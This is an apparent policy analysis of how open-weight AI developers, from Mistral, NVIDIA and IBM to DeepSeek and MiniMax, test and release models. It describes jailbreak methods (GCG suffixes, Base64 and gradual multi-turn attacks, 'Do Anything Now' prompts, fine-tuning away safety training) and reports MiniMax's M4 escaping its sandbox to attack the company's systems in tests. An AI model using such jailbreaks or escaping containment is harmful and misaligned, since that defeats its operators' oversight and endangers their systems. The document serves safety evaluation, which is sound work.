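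Mistral's outside testing seems to have served both to assess the model's security skills and to gather product feedback. When Mistral released the weights, it described its work with security companies as a test of the model's strengths in reproducing and patching flaws, and quoted the consulting firm Booz Allen on how well the model found weaknesses in code. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported that early testers had asked for more control over how long the model thinks, and that Mistral had added two shorter settings. Such feedback is useful for improving the product, but it doesn't show that the model would be of little use to an attacker.

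Mistral also kept training the model during the three weeks. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28% to 41%, so the released version was more capable than the preview. Thinking Machines had done the same with Inkling-Small. If the red team worked mainly with the early version, its findings understate what the published weights can do, unless Mistral repeated the most important tests at the end.

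Other open models were at least as good at this work, which is the best reason to think the release added little danger. On a general index of cybersecurity skill, Large 4 scored 51%, behind two models from Chinese companies, MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (57%).

Some of this testing may have been compulsory. Mistral trained Large 4 on about 3,800 Nvidia chips for roughly two months. If each chip managed 10^15 useful calculations a second, which is around 40% of its maximum, then:

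3,800 × 5.2 million seconds × 10^15 ≈ 2 × 10^25

That is about twice the EU's threshold for compulsory evaluation. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, so Large 4 probably exceeded the threshold but may not have.

### xAI's old Grok models

xAI has published its models late. In March 2024 it released Grok-1, a raw model without the later training that makes a chatbot. In August 2025 it released a second, which Elon Musk called Grok 2.5 and described as the company's best model of the previous year. Musk added that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. The promise gave a date and no safety condition.

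News coverage of xAI's release dealt mainly with the hardware and the licence. Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source* reported that the files take up about 500 gigabytes and that the model needs eight specialised chips to run. Anyone can rent those chips, so the requirement is an obstacle for casual attackers but only an inconvenience for serious ones. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reported that the licence bars people from using the model to train other large AI models. That term protects xAI from competitors and has little to do with safety.

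It is unclear whether xAI tested Grok 2.5 for dangerous capabilities before publishing the weights, or whether it tried retraining the model for harm. The delay before release gave some protection, because stronger open models, including gpt-oss, were already available by then. xAI also had a chance to see how people misused Grok 2.5 during the months it ran on the company's servers. But those users had not retrained the model, so their use of it shows little about what someone could do with a retrained version.

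Outlook Business reported in *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5, But License Restrictions Spark Debate* that earlier versions of Grok had produced hateful and conspiratorial answers, which xAI could fix because it hosted those versions.

xAI's risk management framework, which the company updated in the month of the release, has a threshold that works poorly for open weights. For dangerous subjects such as biological and chemical weapons, it accepts a model that answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. This is a sensible minimum for a hosted chatbot, but a model could pass while knowing a great deal about weapons.

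| | Google: Gemma 4 | Mistral: Large 4 | xAI: Grok 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights published | From April 2026 | October 2026 | August 2025 |
| Tests described | Breaches of content policy, with filters off | Red-teaming focused on hacking; refusal of malicious cyber requests | Unclear |
| Testers | Google; no outside tester named | Mistral, security companies, vetted partners and state authorities | Unclear |
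| Version modified for harm | None described | In part: less moderation and more hacking ability | Unclear |
| Main safety result | "Minimal" policy violations; no CBRN or hacking results in the technical report | 96.6% of malicious cyber requests refused | Unclear |
| When the result appeared | Technical report in July 2026, three months after the first weights | With the weights | Unclear |

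## What did Microsoft, NVIDIA, IBM and the Allen Institute for AI do?

Microsoft, NVIDIA, IBM and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit, often release open-weight models, mostly ones much smaller than frontier models. These models matter because much other software and research depends on them. Microsoft builds a version of its small Phi model into Windows on some PCs, according to its *Phi Silica platform card*, and another version ran inside its Edge browser for about a year. NVIDIA and IBM offer their Nemotron and Granite models mainly to companies that build products, while researchers use Ai2's OLMo to study how language models learn.

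Of the four, only Ai2 has not signed the Seoul commitments.

### Microsoft's red team and Phi

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how Microsoft trained Phi-3 that year in what it called a "break-fix" cycle. The developers trained the model on examples of safe behaviour, ran automated tests, and passed the best candidates to Microsoft's AI Red Team, a central group independent of the developers. The red team looked for prompts that drew out harmful content, and the developers used its findings to make new training data for the next round.

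Microsoft's red team spent six weeks on Phi-3, according to *PyRIT* (2024), a paper on the software the team used. The team wrote hundreds of prompts and tested candidate versions of the model across 15 categories of harm. Harmful answers fell significantly in every category. Some of that drop may have occurred because the model learned to resist this particular team, since the team's findings had guided its training.

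The red-team exercise for Phi-4, released in December 2024, took two weeks. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) says that the red team posed as both ordinary and hostile users and found several risky behaviours, which the developers addressed with more training. The model held up well against jailbreaks, encoded prompts and long manipulative conversations.

One of the attacks shows how testing an open-weight model should differ from testing a hosted one. The red team used GCG, an algorithm that searches for odd-looking strings of text that make a model comply when added to a request. The team ran the search on an older model, Phi-3-medium, and the resulting strings did not work on Phi-4. This tests a hosted model well, because outsiders cannot run GCG on weights they don't have. But anyone who downloads Phi-4 can run the search on Phi-4 itself, which is a much easier attack.

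The *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (March 2026) gives results for a newer 15-billion-parameter model that also accepts images. The model failed 1.4% of the automated content-safety tests with text prompts and 4.5% of those with images, which are respectable rates for ordinary use. The tests covered breaches of Microsoft's content policies, and it is unclear whether Microsoft also measured the model's knowledge of weapons or its hacking ability.

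Microsoft's newest small open model, the 2.3-billion-parameter Aion Instruct, replaced Phi-4-mini in Edge in November 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*). The same update let developers try calling the model from their own websites, so its behaviour with ordinary users matters even if it is too weak to help build a weapon.

### Does Microsoft's frontier framework apply to Phi?

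Microsoft probably did not apply its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) in full to a 15-billion-parameter Phi model. The framework tracks three dangerous capabilities: CBRN weapons, offensive hacking and advanced autonomy. Microsoft first looks for early signs of them and assesses a model more deeply if it finds any. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a statement on its AI policies, ties these extra steps to "highly capable AI models", which a Phi model of that size may well not be.

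Phi still comes under Microsoft's general rules. The 2026 version of the framework describes a wider risk programme that covers every model the company develops, and Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) says that every Phi release went through pre-deployment review and red-teaming. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) says the company has since strengthened those reviews.

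This arrangement is sensible if Microsoft runs the first, low-effort check on each Phi model and stops when it finds nothing, but less so if it exempts Phi from that check because the models are small. Phi-4 had only 14 billion parameters, yet Microsoft reported that it beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o on the GPQA science exam. Microsoft has not made clear whether it checks Phi models or exempts them. Its testing agreement with CAISI, as announced, doesn't commit it to submitting Phi models.

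### NVIDIA's five risk levels

NVIDIA gives every model a model risk (MR) rating from MR1 to MR5. According to *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), the rating is the highest of three scores, for the model's intended use, capabilities and autonomy. For an MR1 or MR2 model, engineers only have to document their test results. An MR3 model also needs documented safeguards and periodic review. An MR4 model needs a detailed risk assessment and a business unit leader's approval, and an MR5 model needs approval from an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee.

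A Nemotron model is hard to place on this scale. NVIDIA lists "text generation" under MR2, a wide variety of distinct capabilities under MR4, and a wide variety of *undefined* capabilities under MR5. A general-purpose chat model fits all three descriptions, so it should be rated MR5 under the highest-score rule.

But NVIDIA treats MR5 as the level for frontier models, which it defines as models that exceed the most advanced ones in existence. A model that only equalled the best in the world would not qualify, and almost no open-weight model ever would. In August 2025 NVIDIA wrote that it was not developing any frontier models.

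Ten months later NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion of them at each step. The model card calls it "frontier-scale" (NVIDIA, 2026). The phrase may refer only to size, since NVIDIA's page about the Nemotron family, *LLM Info*, promotes the models for their cost and speed rather than for topping leaderboards. It is unclear which risk level NVIDIA gave the model, or whether the committee reviewed it.

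NVIDIA's detailed assessment also gives each hazard a score out of 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Each of the three factors has a maximum of 4, and a hazard scores higher if it is hard to detect or occurs at random. Engineers score the hazard, add safeguards, and score it again. In Simkin and colleagues' example, the score for a model that could spread disinformation drops from 49 to 5 after the addition of a filter on harmful prompts, a limit on how many requests a user can make, and a hidden watermark in the output. The example is only a template, and the formula can't produce a 49.

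None of these safeguards would do much for a downloaded model, because even a watermark that the software adds while generating text is usually easy to switch off. The score for a downloaded copy should therefore stay close to its starting value. Simkin and colleagues accept that NVIDIA has fewer ways to reduce the risk once people can download a model, but their example doesn't show how the scoring should change.

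### What NVIDIA tests, and what it leaves to customers

Before a release, NVIDIA gives top priority to scanning the model with garak, its open-source program that tries many known attacks. This is a good way to find weaknesses that a customer's users might exploit but, like other testing with prompts, it reveals little about a retrained copy.

Simkin and colleagues also promise expert red-teaming and, for frontier models, stress tests against extreme scenarios. They mention the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous science and hacking, as a possible early-warning test. It is unclear whether NVIDIA ran WMDP on Nemotron 3 Ultra. Some of the clearest safety figures for that model are the refusal rates that a competitor, Thinking Machines, published in its model card for Inkling.

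*Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a smaller model, lists 21 people who worked on safety, including three of the four who wrote the risk framework. This overlap should make the developers more likely to follow the framework, but it also means that some of the people who wrote the rules worked on the models those rules cover.

Much of NVIDIA's published safety work consists of tools for other companies. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), a research paper that compares several safety filters, describes two from NVIDIA. One has 8 billion parameters and works in several languages, and the other has 4 billion parameters and lets a company write its own safety rules. NVIDIA also released the training datasets so other developers can train their own filters. NVIDIA's filters have the same limit as Meta's Llama Guard.

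In the model card for Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA likewise tells developers to test the model further when they build it into a product. That is good advice, since a hospital's chatbot and a bank's need different tests. But no customer is responsible for testing what a criminal could do with the weights, so if NVIDIA doesn't do that before release, probably nobody will.

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published a white paper on managing the risks of open-weight models inside companies. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduced the paper. On 1 December NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of shared risk definitions, tests and training methods. According to IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026), a company can use it to find a model's weaknesses, train the model to fix them, and test it again. Cisco contributed tools for checking code and tracing where a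 model came from. Goodfire, which studies how AI models work, is working on monitors to detect harmful intent in a model's internal activity.

In *KI-Agenten auf Speed*, Hintze gave mid-December as the release date. NVIDIA has not said it will, but it could also require its own models to pass Model Risk Bench before release, starting with Nemotron 4 Super, which it plans to release in early 2027.

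NVIDIA's choices matter more because it also helped keep outside testers away. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, published by Tech Policy Press, attributed the apparent exemption of open weights from the US government's voluntary review partly to a campaign that NVIDIA led.

### IBM's certificate

IBM released Granite 4.0, a family of models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, in October 2025. It hired outside auditors, who spent months examining how the company develops AI. According to IBM, the audit made Granite the first open model family certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* reported that the audit covered IBM's training, testing and data governance practices and that Schellman issued the certification.

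An ISO 42001 auditor checks whether an organisation has a proper system for managing AI, including policies, people responsible for them, a way of assessing risks and records showing that staff follow the rules. The standard lets the organisation set its own risk criteria and does not require a particular score on a test of biology or hacking. A developer could therefore earn the certificate without measuring whether its model can help someone make a nerve agent, if its own risk assessment did not call for that.

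The certificate also describes IBM's process, so it would look much the same if next year's Granite were ten times as capable. A capability test provides evidence about one model, but very little about whether the developer will test the next one. The two would work well together if IBM's procedures required worst-case fine-tuning above a certain level of ability, because an outside audit would then be good evidence that IBM did it. It is unclear whether the procedures contain such a requirement.

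IBM's other measures mostly protect its customers. It signs the Granite files cryptographically so that downloaders can check that a file is the one IBM published. Tampered copies are a real danger for businesses, and signing is an easy way to guard against them. But it doesn't stop anyone from retraining Granite for harm.

IBM also publishes Granite Guardian, a family of models that detect risks such as harmful prompts, jailbreak attempts and answers that a source document doesn't support. It offered up to $100,000 for jailbreaks of Granite models in business-like settings with guardrails switched on. The bounty ran through HackerOne, a company that pays outside hackers to find flaws.

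IBM chose that condition because its customers run Granite that way. An attacker would not run it that way. IBM also publishes "base" versions of Granite, according to C# Corner's *IBM Unveils Granite 4.0*, and an attacker could start from those, as with Gemma.

### OLMo and the case for full openness

Ai2 releases the weights of each OLMo model along with its training data, code, evaluation tools and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training.

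The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) gave few details in its safety reporting at first. *EvalCards* (2025), a paper on how developers report evaluations, found that Ai2 had given OLMo 2's safety as one average over six datasets, so readers couldn't tell whether the model did badly on, say, toxicity or bias. The paper also found no risk assessment and no process for reporting flaws.

Ai2 gave separate scores in *Olmo 3* (2025). It reused its earlier safety tests and added four that it had not used during development, which matters because developers can unintentionally tune a model to tests they run repeatedly. One of the added tests, WMDP, appears to be the most direct check of weapons-related knowledge that any of these four developers has described for its models, though multiple-choice questions are only a first step.

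Ai2 published some unflattering results. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored only about 20 out of 100 for safety on a set of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which tell the model to play a character without rules. The models Ai2 compared it with scored between 2 and 83. Ai2 deserves credit for publishing the score, which also shows how little the safety training would slow down an attacker.

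Supporters of full openness argue that outsiders can test a model better than its own developer can. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) argues more broadly that science and society need more than weights. Access to training data is especially useful for safety. OpenAI said that it had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data, but outsiders cannot check this. They can search OLMo's training data, and use its checkpoints to see when an ability appeared and which data came just before it.

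Some of this research is inexpensive. *Output Dilution* (2026) used software for Apple computers to examine an OLMo model at checkpoints from 20 billion tokens of training onwards. The paper studied how the model's parts store information, not whether the model was dangerous, but safety researchers could use the same checkpoints.

Repeating the training is another matter. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) cites about 56 days on 1,024 chips for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model:

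56 × 24 × 1,024 ≈ 1.4 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, that comes to nearly $3 million. Few outside groups could afford to train a second version without the biology data to see what difference that data made.

The main weakness of the argument is that outsiders get the data and the weights on the same day as everyone else, so whatever they find comes too late to stop the release. No one is required to look for problems, either. Full openness also adds less than it may seem to the most important test, worst-case fine-tuning, which requires only the weights and which outsiders can already do on any open-weight model. The data and checkpoints help explain *why* a model is dangerous and build a safer successor.

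Ai2 could get most of the benefits of both by giving a few outside testers everything a month before release. For a model as dangerous as the best closed ones, that would be far better than relying on whoever happens to download it.

### Was lighter testing reasonable?

| Example | Parameters | Main safety evidence | Evidence on dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Phi-4-reasoning-vision | 15 billion | Failed 1.4% of text tests and 4.5% of image tests | Unclear |
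| NVIDIA: Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | Company policy of a garak scan before release; refused 77.6% of harmful FORTRESS requests | Unclear |
| IBM: Granite 4.0 | 3 to 32 billion | Certified process, signed files, bug bounty | Unclear |
| Ai2: Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | Separate scores for refusals, jailbreaks and bias | WMDP questions |

Skipping weeks of expert testing was mostly reasonable for the three smaller families. OpenAI had judged in August 2025 that gpt-oss-120b fell short of its High threshold even after worst-case fine-tuning. Granite 4.0 and Olmo 3 came out later that year and were weaker general models, so they were very unlikely to be more useful for making weapons. The same reasoning probably covers the small Phi models.

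An automated set of questions such as WMDP is still worth running because it costs very little compared with training a model. If a nonprofit can run it, so can Microsoft and IBM. Publishing the scores would let outsiders see when a family of models was nearing the point where it needed more testing.

Limited testing was normal among open-weight developers. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the paper's criteria for testing in proportion to risk, and most met none. Casper et al. found that none of the technical reports they examined described a staged release.

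Nemotron 3 Ultra is the exception to this fairly relaxed verdict. It has nearly five times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b and came out ten months later, so OpenAI's results can't serve as an upper bound for it. NVIDIA may have had good evidence that the model was safe to publish, and stronger open models may already have been available. But a model that NVIDIA calls "frontier-scale" needed worst-case fine-tuning, and NVIDIA, one of the world's richest companies, could easily have paid for it.

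## What have Chinese open-weight developers promised, tested and published?

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, and Western developers point to those models to justify their own releases. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss in 2025, and Thinking Machines for Inkling in 2026. If a Chinese developer publishes a dangerous model, other developers can more easily argue that their own models add little risk.

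The main Chinese open-weight developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and MiniMax. They published very little with their 2025 releases about whether the models could help someone make a weapon or break into a network. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy on when it would withhold a model's weights.

### The commitments of December 2024

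In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu (now called Z.ai). The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, including by red-teaming, and be more open about what the models can and can't do. They also promised to protect data and infrastructure and to support research on frontier safety.

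The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so the promise to test is broad. Chinese law already required companies to check public chatbots for banned content, and a company could count those checks towards its promise without testing its models for knowledge of biological weapons.

The signatories did not promise to set thresholds beyond which they would withhold a model, a promise companies had made at Seoul seven months earlier. A developer could red-team a model, get a bad result and publish the weights anyway without breaking these commitments. Zhipu and MiniMax had also signed the Seoul commitments, which required both thresholds and a published frontier safety framework. It is unclear whether either company has published a framework.

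### A Chinese framework with red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published their own thresholds in July 2025. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for unacceptable risks. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model with routine care. Between the two lines, the developer should add safeguards and control who gets access. Past the red line, it should suspend deployment, development or both.

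This framework is only advice unless a developer adopts it. DeepSeek's new policy refers to version 2.0 for its own red lines.

### DeepSeek R1, before and after peer review

DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. The accompanying paper reported R1's scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, but no results on misuse. It mentioned safety training mainly to explain why R1 scored lower than an older DeepSeek model on a Chinese test of simple facts. R1 had learned to refuse some of the questions.

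A longer version, with a proper safety evaluation, appeared in *Nature* that September. DeepSeek expanded what it said about safety after the journal's reviewers asked for more detail. It tested R1 for harmful answers both alone and with the "risk control system" from its hosted service, in which a keyword list flags suspicious conversations and a second model reviews them. DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate without that system, about level with a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and much better with it.

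In the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that jailbreaks could get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, that its stronger reasoning made such plans more workable, and that fine-tuning could undo the safety training of a public model. DeepSeek's tests of R1 without its filter also measured something close to what a downloader would get.

All this came eight months after DeepSeek released R1's weights, and the tests measured only how often the model gave harmful answers. Still, the episode shows that DeepSeek could produce a reasonable safety evaluation when asked by someone it wanted to satisfy.

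### Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax

Moonshot's July 2025 paper on Kimi K2 describes red-teaming of K2, two DeepSeek models and a Qwen model. Moonshot used Promptfoo, an open-source program that writes hostile prompts, to test them on subjects including cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons. Some prompts made the request directly, some encoded it in Base64, and others worked up to it gradually over a conversation. The encoded requests almost never succeeded, while the gradual approach generally did better. But Moonshot used only three prompts for each combination of subject and attack, so a single answer could change a score substantially.

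In its August 2025 paper on GLM-4.5, Z.ai reported the model's results on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as ethics, privacy, mental health and illegal activities. GLM-4.5 scored close to Kimi K2 and did worst on unfairness and bias. To do well on this test, a model has to identify what people consider unsafe, but a model that does well could also be able to explain how to culture a dangerous virus.

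Alibaba's May 2025 paper on Qwen3 reported dozens of tests of reasoning, coding and languages but gave no results for weapons or misuse in hacking. Four months later the company released Qwen3Guard, a family of filters that label text as safe, controversial or unsafe. They have the same limit as Meta's Llama Guard. MiniMax's June 2025 paper on its M1 model described how to train a reasoning model cheaply and gave no safety results.

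Competitors have published some comparable figures for the 2026 flagship models. In Thinking Machines' tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused far fewer harmful requests than the models from Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and MiniMax. These companies work under the same laws, so the gap probably reflects how much effort each one chose to put into refusals.

DeepSeek also commissioned an outside assessment of the August version of V4 Pro from Concordia AI, which published it on 25 November, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). The policy followed eight days later.

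### What DeepSeek's policy covers

The document is a 12-page summary of DeepSeek's internal rules. DeepSeek began by restating its commitment to open weights, which it said speed up research and let outsiders inspect its models. It said it wanted to manage the risks of publishing weights while keeping the benefits, and that it did not consider openness itself a risk.

DeepSeek will test its models in four areas:

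- *Cyberattacks*, particularly the ability to launch them on a large scale.
- *Chemical and biological risks*, meaning help with any stage from designing a weapon to using it.
- *Harmful manipulation*, in which a model persuades or deceives large numbers of people, or a few people who make important decisions.
- *Loss of control*, in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model.

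赵 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* that the last area on DeepSeek's list includes models that copy or improve themselves, seek power, or resist changes to their goals. The list is broader than the one OpenAI used in its worst-case study of gpt-oss.

In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators have to assess what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given form of release can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

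Whether a model tends to cause harm is useful to know when assessing the risk of loss of control. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explained DeepSeek's reasoning that a model able to deceive people poses a different risk if it has no tendency to do so. That tendency should matter much less for deliberate misuse, because a criminal who downloads a model supplies the bad intention and can train away any reluctance the model has.

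The answer to the third question depends on the form of release, so DeepSeek will approve hosted services and open weights separately. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explained that a model approved for the website and API does not automatically qualify for download. DeepSeek will run a guardrail-free evaluation in all four areas on every model it plans to publish.

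### The three levels

DeepSeek assigns each candidate model a level by comparing it with the strongest open-weight models and the leading models available only through an API. It does this separately for each risk area because a model with a mediocre overall ranking may still be exceptionally good at one dangerous task.

| Level in a risk area | How the candidate compares | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
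|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete its ordinary assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Carry out a red-line analysis, apply safeguards, complete the guardrail-free evaluation, consider a staged release, and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Show through a red-line analysis that the remaining risk is below the red line by a documented safety margin, and get the committee's approval |

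At L2, DeepSeek must prioritise safeguards that still work after release, which favours measures such as removing hazardous material from the training data.

According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek will not go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It can postpone the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous abilities.

The red-line analysis measures danger directly, while the levels only compare models with each other. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported that DeepSeek took its approach from version 2.0 of the Shanghai and Concordia framework, which has five kinds of red line across the four areas. An analyst considers where and how the model will run, who might misuse it or what else might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible.

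Once the weights are public, DeepSeek has to assume the worst about the first two, so its argument that the model is safe depends mostly on what the model can't do.

DeepSeek will also estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, and how uncertain those estimates are. It will record both the model's marginal contribution to the risk and its cumulative contribution. Recording the cumulative contribution could help catch a series of small increases that add up to a large one, which a developer could miss by comparing each model only with the last.

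### One invented model, step by step

Suppose DeepSeek has a new model and tests it without external guardrails. These scores are invented, and higher means more capable of causing harm:

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 58 | 52 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 44 | 51 | 70 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 66 | 55 | 64 | L3 |
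| Loss of control | 30 | 41 | 60 | L1 |

The new model averages 49.5, slightly below the open reference average of 49.75. But DeepSeek judges each area separately, so it has to deal with an L2 in hacking and an L3 in manipulation. If it used an overall ranking, it could treat the model as L1 and publish the weights after routine checks.

DeepSeek might approve the hosted version fairly quickly, since it could watch for accounts producing propaganda in bulk. Before releasing the weights, it would have to meet the L2 conditions for hacking and then show that the manipulation risk was far enough below the red line. Its analysts might argue that a propagandist would still need thousands of convincing social media accounts, which the model could not supply. If they recorded a margin on that basis and the committee accepted it, DeepSeek could publish the weights.

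If DeepSeek could not show a margin, it might train the model to be less persuasive. If that lowered the score from, say, 66 to 60, the model would be L2 in manipulation, and the committee could approve it under the easier conditions. But someone who downloaded the model might train the ability back up. It is unclear whether DeepSeek would check for this with worst-case fine-tuning, which goes further than the guardrail-free evaluation it has promised.

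The model's hacking level could change even if DeepSeek didn't change the model. If another company published an open model that scored 60 while DeepSeek was still deciding, DeepSeek's new model would drop from L2 to L1, and DeepSeek would no longer have to do a red-line analysis of the model's hacking ability.

### How much depends on the scores

The levels also depend on how hard DeepSeek tries to bring out each model's abilities. In the hypothetical example, if low-effort prompting lowered the new model's hacking score by seven points, the model would drop from L2 to L1. An error of that size is realistic, since differences in prompts alone produced a larger gap when three governments tested Llama 3.1 405B. A company that wants to publish a model has little reason to look for those extra points.

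Refusals by closed models could distort the levels in the other direction. DeepSeek can test its own model without guardrails, but it can reach a competitor's closed model only through an API, with all its safeguards on. The closed models that refused Mistral's software-flaw test scored near zero, so almost any model that complied would count as L3 by comparison. To avoid this distortion, DeepSeek would have to use tests that closed models don't refuse, or estimate what they could do if they complied.

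DeepSeek's next flagship will probably have to meet the extra requirements in at least one area. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led the open models in Mistral's cybersecurity comparison. If DeepSeek counts its own published models among the references, a successor that is even slightly better at hacking would start at L2.

### Who decides

An AI science and technology ethics committee oversees the policy and must approve the release of any weights at L2 or L3. Its members, of whom there must be at least seven, including a chair and two vice-chairs, come from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It also receives risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. It can invite outside experts if it thinks they are needed, but does not have to.

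According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases. This helps protect the tests, since the evaluators won't answer to the people managing the release. It protects the final decision less, because some committee members come from the teams that build and sell the model. Liu questioned whether companies would keep their own safety promises when these conflicted with commercial interests.

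Concordia AI, the most obvious outside check, co-wrote the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines, and DeepSeek commissioned it to test V4 Pro. Concordia therefore understands the rules well, but a second tester that had no part in writing them would be more likely to notice if the red lines were in the wrong place.

### What outsiders will be able to see

DeepSeek promised to publish a model card with every general-purpose model. In each card, it will confirm that it assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas covered, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and explain why it released the model. If DeepSeek does this properly, its cards will contain more about dangerous capabilities than Google's report on Gemma 4 does.

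The most important part, DeepSeek's full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model, may stay private because the company has not committed to publishing it. ChinaTechNews pointed out that DeepSeek also relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. A "sufficient" margin could mean that the model would have to become ten times as capable to cross the red line, or that one committee member thought it fell a little short. 程 regarded measuring the margin as one of the policy's real tests.

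DeepSeek's post-release measures are necessarily weaker. It will monitor public reports and research about its published models and accept complaints through a contact address. It also says its licence and terms of use will cover the harms in all four areas. But DeepSeek publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use them for any purpose, so to do this it would need to attach separate terms or change the licence.

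### A missing file

On 4 December, the day after the policy appeared, 观察者网 noticed that the file was gone from DeepSeek's website. The outlet had to rely on copies that readers had saved, and it gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have been correcting a mistake or reconsidering the policy. A company is free to withdraw a voluntary policy. DeepSeek is not yet known to have used the new rules to decide on any release.

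### MiniMax M4

That month, MiniMax described much more alarming results for its new flagship, M4, which has 2.7 trillion parameters. According to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), MiniMax found that the model could break published encryption methods that had no publicly known breaks. It also found and patched many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software. In some tests, M4 combined several flaws to escape its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where testers run a model, and attack MiniMax's own systems. The company strengthened its defences as a result.

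This disclosure is much more informative than MiniMax's disclosure for M1, which included no safety results. MiniMax reported M4's capabilities, while most of its competitors have reported only what their models refuse to do.

MiniMax restricted some of M4's abilities in the public version and offered them separately to a limited group of approved Chinese research institutions. According to 观察者网, Alibaba and Tencent have also announced they will reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models to make open release safer.

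Weakening the model itself is the right kind of measure for open weights, but how well it works depends on the method. If a developer leaves material about hacking out of the training data, an attacker has to find that material and teach it to the model. A short round of fine-tuning could be enough to undo the change if the developer instead trains a finished model to do badly at hacking. MiniMax could test how easily its own change can be undone by giving a skilled team the public version of M4 and a few weeks to restore the abilities the company removed.

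## When did developers hold weights back, and was safety the reason?

Between 2024 and 2026, developers postponed or withheld the weights of more than a dozen models that they had announced or already hosted. A company may wait because it is still testing a model's safety, but also because the model is disappointing, the hosted version makes money, or the software for running it is not ready. Safety is the most flattering reason, and a company can easily claim it afterwards.

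Four questions help to tell a safety delay from a commercial one:

- Did the developer give safety as its reason before or during the wait?
- Did it name a test that it still had to run?
- Did a result change the model or the release?
- Did it publish the result?

An honest developer can answer no to the third question, because a model that passes its tests may need no changes. If all four answers are no, safety was probably not the main reason for holding the weights back, though the developer may have had a real concern that it kept private.

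### Behemoth

Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with about two trillion parameters, on 5 April 2025, the day it published the weights of two smaller Llama 4 models. Meta was still training Behemoth but had already used it to help train the smaller models.

The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had postponed the release of Behemoth because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. In July, The New York Times reported that leaders of Meta's new superintelligence lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth and building a closed model instead. Meta never published the weights. Weak performance and a change of management are enough to explain why, and no dangerous test result is publicly known.

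Meta also held back weights for legal reasons. In July 2024 it said it would not offer its upcoming multimodal Llama models in the European Union because it found the regulatory environment unpredictable. That September, the licence for its Llama 3.2 models that accept images excluded people and companies based in the EU. Everyone else could download them, so the exclusion did little to prevent misuse.

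### Meta becomes more careful

On 30 July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). He had said something similar in an April 2024 interview, so this was less of a change in position than it seemed.

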